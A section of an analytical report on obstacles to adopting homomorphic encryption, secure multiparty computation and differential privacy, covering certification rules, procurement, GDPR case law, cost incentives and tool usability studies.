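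The rule is this strict for a good reason, since a hospital's purchasing department could not have noticed the leak that Li and Micciancio found in CKKS. But the rule also treats FHE as no better than sending the scan unencrypted, which clearly misstates the risk. An agency may respond by having an authorised cloud provider process readable data, which an attacker who gets into the server can see. One aim of FedRAMP's 2025 policy is to avoid a similar danger, that of encouraging providers to leave out encryption altogether.

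TEEs have an advantage under these rules because they use conventional encryption, which a laboratory can validate. Under FedRAMP's policy, a secure enclave on a device can be a cryptographic module. A certificate for a chip's encryption doesn't rule out every flaw that might expose data during processing, but federal buyers can check for one, and FHE suppliers have no equivalent.

### FedRAMP's 2026 rules

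The cloud rules have become more flexible. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) divides certified services into four classes. Class A and B providers can choose whether to use validated modules to protect federal customers' data. Class C providers should use them, and Class D providers must. Providers in Classes B to D have to document which modules they use and whether each is validated. New rules apply to existing certifications from 1 January 2027, with a grace period.

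This requirement therefore wouldn't prevent an FHE service from getting a Class A or B certification. But certification only covers FedRAMP's requirements for the provider. NIST's rule still applies to the agency, so a veterans' hospital that requires cryptographic protection for its scans could find a certified FHE service and be unable to rely on its homomorphic encryption. A cautious official would probably follow the stricter of the two sets of rules.

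The 2025 policy lets providers use an unvalidated module, but in most cases they must document a plan for moving to a validated one and report their progress. This works for a new version of a conventional product that is waiting for its certificate. An FHE supplier could write such a plan but could not give a completion date, because that would depend on NIST approving an FHE scheme.

FedRAMP lets providers count updated versions of a validated module as validated, so that they can fix security flaws without waiting for a new certificate. In a note on 5 October 2026, it explained that this doesn't extend to new algorithms that no laboratory has tested. A vendor can't validate a module for AES, add FHE in the next update and claim that the certificate covers both.

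### What two FHE vendors had certified

Some products sold for homomorphic encryption have government certificates. DataKrypto, a Californian company whose fully homomorphic encryption products include one for AI, has had two. The table draws on NIST's *Certificate #4677* (2024) and NIST's *Certificate #5175*.

| | Certificate 4677 | Certificate 5175 |
|---|---|---|
| Module | DataKrypto Fully Homomorphic Encryption Module | DataKrypto Module for FHEnom |
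| Issued | 22 February 2024 | 10 March 2026 |
| Standard | FIPS 140-2 | FIPS 140-3 |
| Status | Historical | Active until 26 August 2029 |
| Approved algorithms | AES, Triple-DES, RSA, DSA and ECDSA signatures, hashes, random number generators | Largely the same, plus newer hashes and signatures and methods for agreeing on keys |
| Homomorphic scheme among them | No | No |

The testing of the first module did not cover fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), although the module's name suggests that it did. DataKrypto's *FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024), the public document that describes what the certificate covers, lists the module's services as conventional encryption, signatures, hashing, key generation and random numbers. At start-up the module checks itself by running algorithms such as AES on inputs with known answers, and none of these checks involves a homomorphic scheme.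 The policy also lists algorithms that the module contains but that users must not run in approved mode. FHE isn't on that list either, which indicates that the homomorphic code is outside the tested module.

According to the policy, the module manages keys, checks that data is intact and secures communications for DataKrypto's products. These functions are useful because an FHE service can't keep data private if its secret key is badly protected. But the list of algorithms looks like that of a general-purpose cryptographic library. It includes Triple-DES, an old cipher that an FHE product has little reason to need. The security firm SafeLogic, which sells conventional cryptographic modules of its own, prepared the policy.

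The second module's certificate describes the module as a "cryptographic engine" for the company's FHE software, including FHEnom for AI. The certificate lists only approved algorithms, so it doesn't show whether the module also contains unapproved homomorphic code. Either way, the validation gives no assurance about the FHE.

Both certificates also carry a warning that there is no assurance of the minimum strength of the keys the module generates. The first module takes its initial randomness from outside, and under its policy the application is responsible for supplying enough of it. If the homomorphic code gets its random numbers from this module, an application that supplies too little randomness could weaken them without affecting the certificate.

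The evaluation of Enveil's software is a similar case to DataKrypto's certificates. The software searches a database without revealing the query to the database's owner. *NIAP's Validation Report for the Enveil ZeroReveal® Compute Fabric Server v4.6.3* (2024) describes tests that a laboratory ran between July 2023 and May 2024 under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security evaluations that NIAP oversees in the US. The tests covered features such as encrypted connections and password storage. The report explicitly excludes the homomorphic encryption, including its algorithms and "the security strength of the resultant ciphertext". The laboratory searched public records for known flaws in SEAL, the product's homomorphic encryption library, but this search did not test how Enveil uses the library.

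Enveil had said that an earlier Common Criteria certification provided assurance for governments and banks and verified the company's capacity for "nation-state level deployments". If the earlier evaluation had the same limits, that assurance didn't cover the feature that sets the product apart. Buyers have to read NIAP's report to learn of the exclusion, though the report is clear about it.

Buyers at the UK workshop asked for certification because they couldn't assess the products themselves. But these certificates can also mislead such buyers. A bank with no cryptographers may see a government certificate on an FHE product and assume that experts have checked the FHE. To help, certification has to cover the homomorphic scheme, which first requires an approved specification to test against.

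### Testing delays and volume

Even conventional products can wait a long time for validation. According to the consultancy Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation by February 2024. NIST then offered provisional certificates, which last two years instead of five, for modules submitted before 2024. NIST (2025) called the process "heavily manual" and out of step with the speed of the industry. NIST (2026) acknowledged that reviews had struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases, and the agency is exploring automation.

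The program still handles many products. *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report for NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Program* (O'Reilly and Rigopoulos, 2026) lists 262 products tested in the year to September 2025. The largely automated algorithm tests covered 1,598 implementations.

More recent figures suggest that the queue is getting shorter. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) listed 181 on 30 November. If the 285 and 181 figures count the same things, the queue fell by more than a third in about four months. At the 2025 rate of 262 a year, NIST would need roughly eight months to clear 181 modules.

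Thirteen modules on the November list were waiting for a review to start. Nine had entered that stage less than five weeks earlier, while the other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been there since 2025. The list doesn't include reasons, but NIST may not be responsible for the wait, because the laboratory has to pay a fee before a review can begin. The list shows only when each module entered its current stage, so it is a poor guide to the total time from submission to certificate.

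ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process can take 18 to 30 months and easily cost $200,000 or more, including laboratory and consultancy fees. It also estimates a wait of close to two years for a review, but the November list doesn't support that figure for most modules. The cost estimate is for makers of specialised security hardware, so a small software module may cost less, though a start-up with few customers would still notice the expense.

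The change of standard put extra pressure on vendors. NIST stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2 years ago but let agencies keep buying products with existing certificates. It scheduled the remaining certificates to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep modules on that list in existing systems but may not use them in new ones. FedRAMP let cloud providers without a certified replacement keep the old module or adopt a new one before it was certified, as long as they recorded the choice as an open vulnerability.

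DataKrypto had already faced this problem. According to the entry *DataKrypto Fully Homomorphic Encryption Module* in sec-certs, a database of security certificates, the company's first certificate expired on 15 October 2025. The second came almost five months later. Unless DataKrypto had another validated module, agencies that required one could not put its products into new systems during the gap.

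Agencies can't rely on FHE today because NIST has not approved a homomorphic scheme, so even a module that passed testing immediately would not include a validated one. Testing queues would matter after NIST approved a scheme, and laboratories would also need instructions for testing it. NIST published ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers, in August 2024. It added testing guidance for this type of method in September 2025, according to its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*.

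The quantum-resistant methods also show how quickly vendors can respond to a new standard. In fiscal 2025, NIST validated 170 implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a signature method published on the same day as ML-KEM. This supports the view that approving an algorithm leads vendors to build and test products. But vendors also know that agencies will have to replace their old products, because NIST plans to require quantum-resistant algorithms by 2035. An FHE standard would have no such deadline, so one shouldn't expect the same response from publication alone.

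### Public buying in the UK and EU

European public buyers work under different rules. The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets them describe what they need by its function or by reference to a standard, as long as they accept equivalents. The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, also steers buyers towards describing function and performance. Neither law treats unapproved cryptography as plaintext, although separate security rules may be stricter for some kinds of data.

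A public hospital in Leeds or Lyon could therefore invite bids for a service that reads scans without exposing them to the supplier. But with no published FHE standard to cite, the hospital would have to write the security requirements itself and judge whether each bid met them. The lack of a standard makes such a purchase harder in Europe and can make it impossible in the US.

Common Criteria certificates could help only a little. Many countries, including the UK and several EU members, recognise one another's certificates within certain limits, but a recognised certificate still covers only what the original evaluation tested. A European buyer who relied on the US report for Enveil would still have no official assessment of its homomorphic encryption.

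The EU is revising its purchasing rules. In October 2026 the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for software that anyone may study and modify, responded to the European Commission's proposal in its *Public Procurement Act* (2026). The foundation says the proposal covers everything from furniture to cleaning services and recognises free software as a way to pursue innovation. The foundation wants public bodies to have the right to study and modify all the software they buy. Several important FHE tools, including HEIR and SEAL, are already open source, so a preference for free software might help suppliers that build on them. Such a preference would let outside experts inspect the code, but the hospital would still have to find and pay those experts. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the law.

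### Government as first customer

A government can also support a technology by paying for it before ordinary buyers are ready. The 2023 US executive order on AI came close to making this a general policy. It told NIST to identify where agencies were using PETs and where they could add them. The order encouraged agencies to use PETs but did not require companies to use them in order to sell AI to those agencies. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

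Work under the order revealed some of the same obstacles that private firms report. At a conference covered by IAPP (2024), the publication of a professional association for privacy specialists, NIST's senior privacy adviser Naomi Lefkovitz said that some agency staff didn't know about PETs and others doubted their value. Lefkovitz added that, without standards, agencies can't tell whether a PET will perform as intended. This is direct testimony that both education and standards matter to public buyers, but it comes from an official at a standards agency and doesn't show how many purchases failed for these reasons.

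Prize competitions are a cheaper form of support. The US and UK governments jointly ran one in 2022 and 2023, with $1.6 million in prizes. Teams trained models to detect financial crime or forecast infections while the data stayed with separate organisations, and other teams attacked the finalists' systems to look for leaks. The winners combined federated learning with tools such as encryption and differential privacy. The competition gave researchers a realistic problem and an independent test, which published papers often lack. It didn't give the winners a government contract, and the prize money would pay for only about eight module validations at the price ABI Research gives.

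Governments have also funded the underlying technology. In 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding four teams to design chips that would speed up FHE. Standards and training can't remove the obstacle of FHE's slowness, which these chips are meant to address. But as of 2026, Huang and colleagues knew of no custom FHE chip on sale.

Moving from a trial to a purchase is especially hard under the US rules. The prize competition used artificial data, which needs no cryptographic protection, so teams could use any method. An agency can run a successful pilot the same way, but the pilot doesn't count as validation, and the rule on unvalidated cryptography applies only when the agency wants to use the system on real patients' records. Agencies that want a pilot to lead to routine use would do better to begin with data that the operator is already cleared to see. The FHE could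 then run as an extra layer on real records while the agency learned what it costs to maintain.

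## Legal uncertainty and weak incentives

US purchasing rules bind federal agencies, but private hospitals and banks mostly decide for themselves whether to use encrypted computation. They may hold back because the law gives them little credit for using these tools and nothing forces them to, and no technical standard would change that. About a quarter of the studies in the Aachen review mention unclear regulatory guidance, and buyers at the UK workshop said no regulator was pushing them. A regulator can reduce uncertainty by answering questions, but an organisation that understands the law may still find that the cryptography costs more than it brings in.

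### Whether encrypted data is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to process the data, from processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. Suppose a hospital sends FHE ciphertexts to a company that runs a model on them. If the ciphertexts are personal data for the company, it is a processor that needs a contract with the hospital and has legal duties of its own, such as reporting breaches. If they aren't, the GDPR doesn't apply to what the company does with them.

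European regulators used to favour a strict answer. In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took the view that pseudonymised data is still personal data, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). Data is pseudonymised when nobody can link it to a person without additional information, such as a list matching codes to names. A ciphertext seems to fit that description, with the hospital's secret key as the additional information.

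The EU's highest court took a more flexible view in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data.

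According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the judges held that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the safeguards really prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB could identify the commenters when it collected their comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data identically. The court's reasoning should apply even more easily to a company holding FHE ciphertexts, because it cannot read the data at all, whereas Deloitte could read the comments.

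However, later draft guidance removes much of this benefit. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which apply the ruling, were open for consultation until 30 October 2026. They require a processor to look at the data from the controller's position. In one example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. The EDPB reasons that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

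On this reading, the company that runs its model for the hospital is handling personal data even though it cannot see the images. The result would be different for a research institute that received records for its own purposes and could not identify the patients. But FHE rarely suits such an institute, because it would not hold the secret key needed to decrypt its results. The server nearly always works for somebody else who holds that key, so the ruling helps least in the most common FHE arrangement.

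The EDPB also notes that encryption, unlike anonymisation, is meant to be reversible. An organisation has to ask whether anyone with access to the data could decrypt it by means they are reasonably likely to use, including breaking the encryption, and it should check again as attacks improve. A technical standard could help with this legal assessment. A hospital that follows a recognised table of parameters can show its regulator why decryption without the key is unrealistic. If it chose its own parameters, it would need an expert to argue the point.

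### Who is responsible in a joint computation

It is harder to decide whether data is personal with MPC because the information needed to identify people is spread over several servers. Under the EDPB's draft, data can be personal for an organisation that could identify people by combining what it has with what others hold, if that combination is reasonably likely.

MPC operators usually answer that they have promised not to collude and have different interests. The EDPB gives both arguments limited weight. A contract is not a legal prohibition and should only complement technical measures that are reliable, verifiable and enforceable. A promise not to collude is hard to verify. The EDPB also warns against relying on a "lack of motivation", since motives change and accidents happen. However, it lets organisations consider the cost and risk of identifying people, which could help operators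 who would lose a valuable business if they were caught colluding.

The table applies the draft to some typical arrangements, though a regulator could reach a different view on the facts.

| Organisation | Likely role | Is the data personal for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that encrypts scans and keeps the key | Controller | Yes |
| Company that runs its model on the ciphertexts for the hospital | Processor | Yes, from the hospital's position |
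| Operator that runs an MPC server on the hospitals' instructions | Processor | Yes, from the hospitals' position |
| Institute that uses pseudonymised records for its own research | Independent recipient | Only if it could realistically identify someone |

Two hospitals that plan a joint computation would probably be joint controllers. The EU's court has held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data, so a hospital could not avoid responsibility by showing that it never saw its partner's records. Under the GDPR, a patient can also claim full compensation from any one of the controllers responsible for the harm. A hospital's lawyers may therefore worry about a partner's mistakes even if they trust the cryptography.

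### How Estonia joined tax and education records

In Estonia, 43% of the students who enrolled in information and communication technology (ICT) courses between 2006 and 2012 had quit by the end of 2012. Universities suspected that employers were hiring them too early. To check, statisticians needed to link education records to tax records, but Estonian law allowed only a few named organisations to receive people's tax data for this kind of analysis.

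In *Students and Taxes* (2016), Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues describe how they used MPC to analyse education and tax records. They worked at Cybernetica, the company behind the software, so they had an interest in its success. The education ministry supplied 623,361 records and the tax office 10,495,760. Each split its data into shares before sending it out. The state's information systems authority, the finance ministry's IT centre and Cybernetica ran the servers. The statisticians sent queries and received only aggregate results.

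The tax office required the team to apply to the data protection regulator. The team sent a description of the data, a risk assessment and a memo explaining the cryptography, and the regulator also asked for a meeting. Explaining the technology to all the experts involved took several months. The regulator then replied that the study, as described, did not process personal data and so needed no permit. This reply removed a major legal obstacle and reassured the server operators, who did not want the legal risk of handling personal data.

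The tax office could still have refused. The finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the source code and tested what an analyst could learn from queries. The centre had no cryptographers who could assess the protocols, so it accepted academic peer review instead. The server operators signed contracts not to collude and to delete the data on an agreed date. The education ministry sent student ID numbers directly to the tax office, outside MPC, which required a separate contract. Without that step, the study would have had to include every citizen's tax payments.

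The usual alternative was to release data only for groups of at least three similar people. An early trial, which Bogdanov (2015) presented at a cryptography conference, left out 54% of master's students and 78% of PhD students. In the later study, the statisticians applied the rule only to the education data for comparison, and still lost 10% to 30% of the sample. Applying it to the tax data as well would have removed 84% to 97%. The losses distorted student employment estimates by 4% to 13%. The full data showed a more interesting pattern than the universities expected. ICT students on bachelor's courses worked no more than other students, although those on master's courses did.

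This is good evidence that legal clarity can make a project possible. The team also succeeded without an ISO standard for MPC, which didn't exist until 2023. But the project was a single study, not routine use. Its specialists had to teach each public body about the technology in turn, and an ordinary hospital would have nobody to do that.

Other projects may also find it hard to get the same answer from a regulator. In a later legal analysis, researchers at the University of Göttingen agreed that the MPC system had not processed personal data, but concluded that no general guidance was possible because someone would have to check that each new study published only summary statistics. Both opinions predate the GDPR's entry into force. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, a regulator might well treat the server operators as processors working for the ministry, which would make the shares personal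 data in the operators' hands.

### Unfinished EU reforms

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws to reduce costs for business. According to *Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, a paper from the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, the package aims to write into law a relative definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal data for an organisation with no realistic way of identifying the person. The think tank supports the idea but notes that the criteria remain uncertain and that the proposal doesn't recognise any specific technology or standard.

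The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that they decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament still had no position four days later. A company planning an encrypted service therefore cannot count on the Commission's definition. Even if that definition becomes law, it may help FHE providers little if regulators continue to judge processors from the controller's position.

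Regulators' decisions on particular cases can add to the confusion. In May 2026 the EDPB accepted a form of anonymisation backed by contracts for click data from Google's search engine, even though it called the data highly unique. A lawyer argued that this conflicts with the EDPB's own guidance (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*). At a consultation event with 115 participants, some wanted concrete examples of PETs they could rely on, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. Such examples would be a kind of best practice, so part of the legal problem supports the claim that adoption needs best practices.

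Regulators can also advise individual projects through a sandbox, a programme in which a company tests a new product with their guidance. The UK's ICO opened one in 2019, and Singapore started one specifically for PETs in 2022. Mastercard used the Singapore sandbox to try FHE for sharing financial crime intelligence between countries, but the trial produced only a proof of concept, which is well short of adoption. A sandbox can give a company the kind of answer that the Estonian team received, but other companies can rely on that answer only if the regulator publishes its reasoning and their projects are similar.

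### Who pays and who benefits

Clear law would still leave the question of who pays. Suppose a hospital would have to spend an extra €300,000 a year on an encrypted service. Without encryption, there is a 2% chance each year that a breach at the supplier exposes patients' scans, causing €20 million of harm. The hospital bears €4 million of that through compensation, fines and extra work, and the patients bear the rest. If encryption prevents the breach entirely, the expected yearly results are as follows. (All the figures are invented.)

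| | Hospital | Patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | −€300,000 | €0 | −€300,000 |
| Expected harm avoided | +€80,000 | +€320,000 | +€400,000 |
| Net result | −€220,000 | +€320,000 | +€100,000 |

The purchase is worthwhile overall, but it leaves the hospital €220,000 a year worse off. The hospital would break even only if the price fell to €80,000 or its own share of the harm rose to €15 million. The benefit is also hard to see, because the finance director sees the bill every year, but in 98 years out of 100 there would have been no breach anyway. The example also overstates the benefit of the cryptography, since thieves could still steal the readable scans from the hospital itself. A supplier that wants to train its own models on customers' data has another reason not to offer encryption, because it would lose access to that data.

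The calculation changes if the hospital cannot legally use the service without encryption. If the service is worth €500,000 a year more to the hospital than its ordinary price, the hospital would gain €200,000 a year by paying for the encryption. In the Estonian study, MPC similarly gave the statisticians data that they could not otherwise have used in full. A law that lets organisations do something new if they use the cryptography may therefore encourage adoption more than one that only punishes breaches.

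IAB UK's *DSIT & ICO publish new tool for privacy enhancing technologies* (2024) describes a tool that the UK government and the ICO released in November 2024 to help organisations weigh such costs and benefits. The tool may help a hospital notice savings it had overlooked, but the hospital still would not receive the patients' €320,000 as income.

The GDPR names encryption as an example of a suitable security measure, and an organisation need not tell individuals about a breach if encryption made their data unintelligible to the intruder. However, ordinary encryption of stored files can bring the same legal benefits and costs much less than FHE. The law requires security appropriate to the risk and takes cost into account, so a hospital can usually comply without FHE.

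Weak legal incentives also cannot explain every case of low adoption. A factory's output is usually not personal data, so the GDPR has little to do with whether a manufacturer uses FHE for machine diagnostics. Yet Kun had heard only rumours of such a system in operation. Something else must be holding back these uses, perhaps price, lack of awareness or too little demand.

### Proposals to reward use

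On 12 November 2026 IAB Europe, the trade association for digital advertising, published a guide asking regulators to reward companies that use PETs. *Less permission, more math* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the guide asks regulators to accept these technologies as evidence of GDPR compliance, treat them as at least a mitigating factor when setting fines, and let them tip the balance in favour of using data without consent. The guide covers all types of PET, so a company could be rewarded without using any cryptography. Both of its examples of PETs in live use trace back to Google.

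A lower fine would probably do little for the hospital in the example. Encryption already prevents the supplier's breach, so the discount could only apply to some other violation. If there is a 1% chance each year of a €2 million fine for such a violation, halving the fine would save an average of €10,000 a year, compared with the €220,000 shortfall. Lower fines might matter more to a large advertising company, which faces bigger fines and can spread the cost of the technology over many customers. Under the GDPR, regulators must already consider an organisation's technical safeguards when they set a fine, so IAB Europe is partly asking for a more explicit version of an existing rule.

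The request about consent could be worth much more, because it affects which data a company may use. The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest". Two days before the guide appeared, the EDPB adopted final guidance on when this applies, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). The organisation must pass three tests in full:

1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real.
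2. The organisation needs the personal data, because no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively.
3. The individuals' interests and rights do not outweigh the organisation's interest.

Protective measures count in the third test, so IAB Europe can already get part of what it wants, but they cannot make up for failing the second. Under the second test, a company relying on legitimate interest would also find it harder to justify processing readable data if an encrypted service became affordable and worked just as well. That argument does not yet apply where the cryptography is slow or expensive.

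The Lisbon Council also argues for incentives. In a paper that followed a January 2026 discussion, the think tank complains that a company can invest in technology that processes everything on the user's device and still have to go through a cumbersome consent process. "The incentive to innovate simply vanishes," it writes. It recommends including non-experts in the debate, clarifying the law faster through dialogue before enforcement, and more enthusiasm from policymakers. Such dialogue could reduce legal uncertainty, but the paper doesn't propose a specific reward that would cover the cost of FHE.

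The paper also cites a survey in which 92% of organisations in a European marketing federation said they used PETs to comply with the GDPR, by which they mostly meant anonymisation and pseudonymisation. Rewarding PETs in general might therefore mostly reward companies for what they already do. To encourage FHE or MPC, regulators would have to reward a specific protection, such as the supplier being unable to read the data.

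Critics object that such credit could excuse unnecessary data collection. Murphy and Shrishak (2026) argue in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that these tools often fall short when people reduce privacy to confidentiality, because the tools do not limit how organisations use the data. Suppose an insurer uses FHE to predict customers' illnesses from their shopping and receives only a risk score for each person. Nobody outside the insurer sees the shopping records, but even if the cryptography works perfectly, customers may still pay more because of what they bought.

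The objection is strongest against a general discount on fines, because a company could collect far more data than it needs and then cite its encryption if a regulator caught it. It is weaker if a company must show that it needs the data before it can claim any credit. The EDPB's tests for legitimate interest already follow that order. A discount on fines could do the same by excluding fines for collecting data that the company should never have had.

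## Training, written guidance and easier tools

Lack of training was the most frequently reported obstacle in the Aachen review, appearing in 14 of its 34 papers. But training can mean anything from an hour's briefing for a hospital director to a doctorate in cryptography, and better software may make some of it unnecessary. User experiments give some idea of how much software can help, although the most informative ones tested differential privacy, not FHE or MPC.

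### What each role needs to know

Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in the Process of Data Privacy Compliance*, interviewed 11 practitioners and then surveyed 24 others about what they wanted to learn. Of the 15 survey respondents in technical jobs, 11 wanted to be able to implement PETs. Only two of the six lawyers and compliance officers did, but four of the six wanted to be able to check statements about what a PET does. Two of the three people in go-between roles, such as data protection officers, wanted to be able to decide which tool suits a given system.

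These are wishes, and people don't always know what they need. Only two of the 15 technical respondents wanted to be able to compare implementations by how effective they are, yet a developer who can't do this may pick an unsafe library. For a hospital that wants a company's model to read its scans, a sensible division of knowledge might look like this:

| Role | Main decision | Needs to know | Can leave to others |
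|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Whether to buy the service, and who receives the results | What the tool hides, from whom, and at what cost | How the encryption works |
| Lawyer | What the contracts must say | Who holds the keys, who could collude, and what the results give away | How to choose parameters |
| Developer | How to connect the service to the hospital's systems | Where to keep the keys, what values the data can take, and how to test the program | Security proofs |
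| Cryptographer | Which scheme and parameters are safe | Known attacks and the limits of each security definition | Whether the predictions help doctors |

### How a sound scheme can fail

Suppose a bank uses an outside company's credit model under FHE. The bank encrypts each customer's record and keeps the secret key, and the company returns an encrypted score. The model computes 3 × (missed payments) + 2 × (recent loans). The developers took their encryption parameters from the HomomorphicEncryption.org tables.

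The developers want to check that encryption isn't distorting the scores. Kun describes how HEIR, Google's compiler, can insert debugging code that decrypts values partway through a calculation. Decryption requires the secret key, so the developers put a copy on the company's server. If they forget to remove that copy before launch, the company can read every record the bank sends. The service still returns the right scores at a normal speed, so the bank has no reason to suspect anything.

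A manager can do as much damage by agreeing that the bank will receive exact scores. A bank employee invents a customer with one missed payment and no loans, and gets a score of 3. A second invented customer, with no missed payments and one loan, scores 2, which gives the employee the company's whole model. A model of this kind with 50 inputs would take 50 queries, and the company couldn't spot the fake customers because it can't read the records.

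The company could limit the number of queries and return only "accept" or "reject". That would make copying the model slower, though not impossible. Returning only a decision would also slow the service, because it requires a comparison, which FHE handles less easily than sums and products. The manager's choice of output therefore affects the developer's design, and the two should discuss it before anyone writes code.

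A similar mistake with MPC is to rent all the servers from one cloud provider, whose administrators might then be able to recombine the shares. A better encryption scheme would not help in any of these cases, because the mathematics is already sound.

### Experiments with differential privacy tools

Ngong, Stenger and colleagues recruited 24 people in the US for *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners* (2024). Half of them already understood the basics of differential privacy. Each participant read a handout and a tutorial, then had an hour to complete three tasks with one of four tools. Using artificial data on restaurant visits, they had to count the visits on each weekday, add up the time visitors spent there and calculate the average.

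All six people who used Diffprivlib, a library from IBM, finished the tasks, but all six, including the three experts, got the second and third tasks wrong because they had not correctly set the lower and upper limits of the data. The library raised no error, and it received the highest satisfaction scores of the four tools. None of the six people who used OpenDP, a stricter library, finished the second task, but the solutions they completed were correct.

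The limits matter because they determine how much noise is needed to hide one person. For example, if an analyst averages the incomes of 1,000 people and caps each income at $200,000, one person can change the average by at most $200. The noise then has a typical size of $200 ÷ ε, where ε is the privacy parameter and a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, that is $200.

If the analyst sets no cap, Diffprivlib works out the limits from the data. Adding one person who earns $10 million would raise the noise to about $10,000. A reader who sees a wildly wrong published average might then suspect that somebody very rich is in the data, which is the kind of fact the noise should hide.

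In *I inherently just trust that it works*, Song, Sarathy and colleagues (2024) asked 17 analysts to calculate an average income of this kind. The Diffprivlib users took 7.5 minutes on average, but most got it wrong at first. The eight OpenDP users took 18.4 minutes and ran into nearly five times as many errors, and two needed a lot of help, but all eight got it right. Diffprivlib warns users who leave out the limits. Five people triggered the warning, and two didn't notice it until the researchers pointed it out. Another thought the highest value in the data was "probably a pretty decent bound to set".

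In *Can Graphical Tools Help Analysts Implement Differential Privacy?*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues tested a tool called DP Wizard with 18 people, 12 of them non-experts. DP Wizard takes users through a series of screens and then writes OpenDP code. Everyone finished, but only five correctly set the limit on how many records one person can contribute. If a visitor came on seven days and the analyst sets the limit to one, the noise is only enough to hide a single visit, not all seven.

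| Study | Tool | Participants who finished | Participants who got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngong and colleagues | Diffprivlib | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 on the second and third tasks |
| Song and colleagues | Diffprivlib | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 at the first attempt |
| Song and colleagues | OpenDP | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 at the first attempt |
| Dibia and colleagues | DP Wizard | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 set the contribution limit correctly |

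Fourteen of the wizard's users felt confident changing the code it had written, but only four could tell whether their changed analysis was correct. Dibia and colleagues conclude that all participants "correctly completed the study tasks", which is hard to reconcile with their figures. The wizard removed most of the difficulty of writing code, but it could not determine how often people visit the restaurant.

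The samples are small, and Song's team designed the tasks to bring out the differences between the two libraries, one of which a team member develops. Still, the results suggest that the choice of tool can matter more than prior knowledge, since experts and novices made the same mistake with Diffprivlib. A tool can also be both familiar and safe. In Ngong and colleagues' test, people liked that Tumult Analytics resembled software they already knew, and every solution they completed with it was correct.

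### What carries over to encrypted computation

Mahankali and Hallett (2026), in *Usability Issues in Differential Privacy Libraries*, doubt that much can be learned about cryptography from experience with differential privacy. They sorted 2,021 reports from the public issue trackers of five differential privacy libraries and attributed 31.5% to developers using the library's functions incorrectly. More than two-thirds of the reports came from a single project, PySyft. They argue that cryptographic libraries cause different problems, partly because encryption "either works correctly or it fails", whereas differential privacy involves gradual trade-offs.

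That description fits file encryption, but FHE has more in common with differential privacy. Developers have to trade precision against speed, and a service with unsafe parameters still returns correct answers. People could therefore finish an FHE program and be satisfied with the tool without noticing that the program fails to protect the data, as the Diffprivlib users did.

Parameters are easier to choose in FHE than in differential privacy. A compiler can look up safe ciphertext sizes in a published table, but no table gives the right cap on incomes for a differentially private analysis. Better tools may therefore remove more of the expert work from FHE, though someone must still decide who should hold the key and who should receive the result.

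There is less direct evidence about people who build with these methods. Agrawal and colleagues' nine interviews are among the most useful sources, but they record experts' opinions and didn't test anyone. *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023) discusses earlier research on MPC users, which found that simple examples helped people trust the technology and that a spreadsheet-like interface made them more confident. That confidence can be a drawback as well as a benefit, given how much people liked Diffprivlib.

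*SoK*, a 2024 review of how software developers use PETs, found that published projects rarely describe how developers built the technology into their software, and concludes that it is unclear how most developers use the libraries that researchers discuss. *When Security Meets Usability* (2026) studied non-specialist developers' experience of working with two libraries for quantum-resistant cryptography, a neighbouring field. It did not study the libraries' security, so it can't show whether the easier library was also safer.

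### Training and courses

None of the three differential privacy experiments compared trained people with untrained ones. In Ngong and colleagues' study, everyone received the handout and tutorial, and nine of the 12 novices said the tutorial helped them. The Diffprivlib group improved the most on a short test of differential privacy, going from 15 to 20 correct answers out of 24. A course that ended with such a test would have been judged a success, even though the same group got every answer to the second and third tasks wrong.

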